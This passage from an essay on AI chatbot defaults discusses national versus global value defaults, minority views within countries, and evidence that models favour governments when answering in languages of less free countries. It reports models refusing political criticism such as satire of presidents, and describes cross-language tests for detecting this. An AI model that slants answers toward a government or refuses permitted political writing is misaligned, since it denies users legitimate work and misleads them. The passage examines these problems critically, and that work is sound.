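Language is also only a rough guide to where someone lives or what they believe. A Russian speaker may live in Moscow, Riga or Tel Aviv, and one who lives abroad may have left Russia because of its politics.

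### Separate defaults

A developer could write a default for each country or community instead of relying on the model to guess from the language. OpenAI suggests that future consultations might define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. The developer would have to decide which behaviour may vary. OpenAI already lets a model adjust its tone and style to the context, but requires an explicit instruction before the model departs from objectivity. For example, a chatbot might be more formal in Japan but give Japanese users the same account of the Second World War as other users.

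One objection is that a national default can silence minorities within the country. Suppose 80 percent of people in a country think a wife should obey her husband and 20 percent don't. A default based on the majority's view would give a woman in the minority the same advice she already hears from her neighbours. The model could even exaggerate the consensus, as Ziaei's model did when it gave nearly all Nigerians the same answer.

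Supporters of national defaults can reply that a single global default also silences minorities, often more completely. A religious group that makes up 30 percent of a small country has some influence on a national default and almost none on a global one. But this argument applies only to groups whose views are also in the minority worldwide. The woman in the example disagrees with most people in her country but may well agree with most people elsewhere, in which case a global default would suit her better.

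A better reply is for the developer to build the default only from rules that each group within the country supports, as Huang and colleagues did in the United States. The rule about obedience would then fail, and the chatbot could describe both views within whatever human-rights limits the developer has set. Letting users choose a different default would also help some people, but OpenAI describes defaults as powerful, and a woman who shares a phone with her husband may not feel free to change the setting.

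A second objection is that answers in some languages may reflect the government's position. Waight and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that models tended to be more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. When the researchers further trained an open model on Chinese state-coordinated media, its answers about China's political system became more positive. The comparison between languages shows only a correlation, but the training experiment shows how such a difference could arise without the developer intending it.

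Refusals can have a similar effect. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that many major models may be spreading restrictions that reflect governments' efforts to suppress criticism. If a model won't write political criticism, every product built on it may have the same gap, and users may not notice.

Match scores can't show whether people in these countries really hold such views, and so whether the model is only matching its users. State media influence survey respondents as well as training text, and some respondents may hide their opinions from an interviewer. A model that repeated the government's position could then get a high score even if people privately disagreed with it.

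Developers can at least test for the problem by asking the same questions about a government in several languages and having native speakers compare the answers. If a model describes a protest as peaceful in English and as a riot in Chinese, at least one description needs correcting. The English one could be wrong, since English sources have biases too, so the reviewers need evidence about the protest itself. For requests such as a satirical poem about a president, developers can check whether the model refuses more often in one language, or for one president, than for others.
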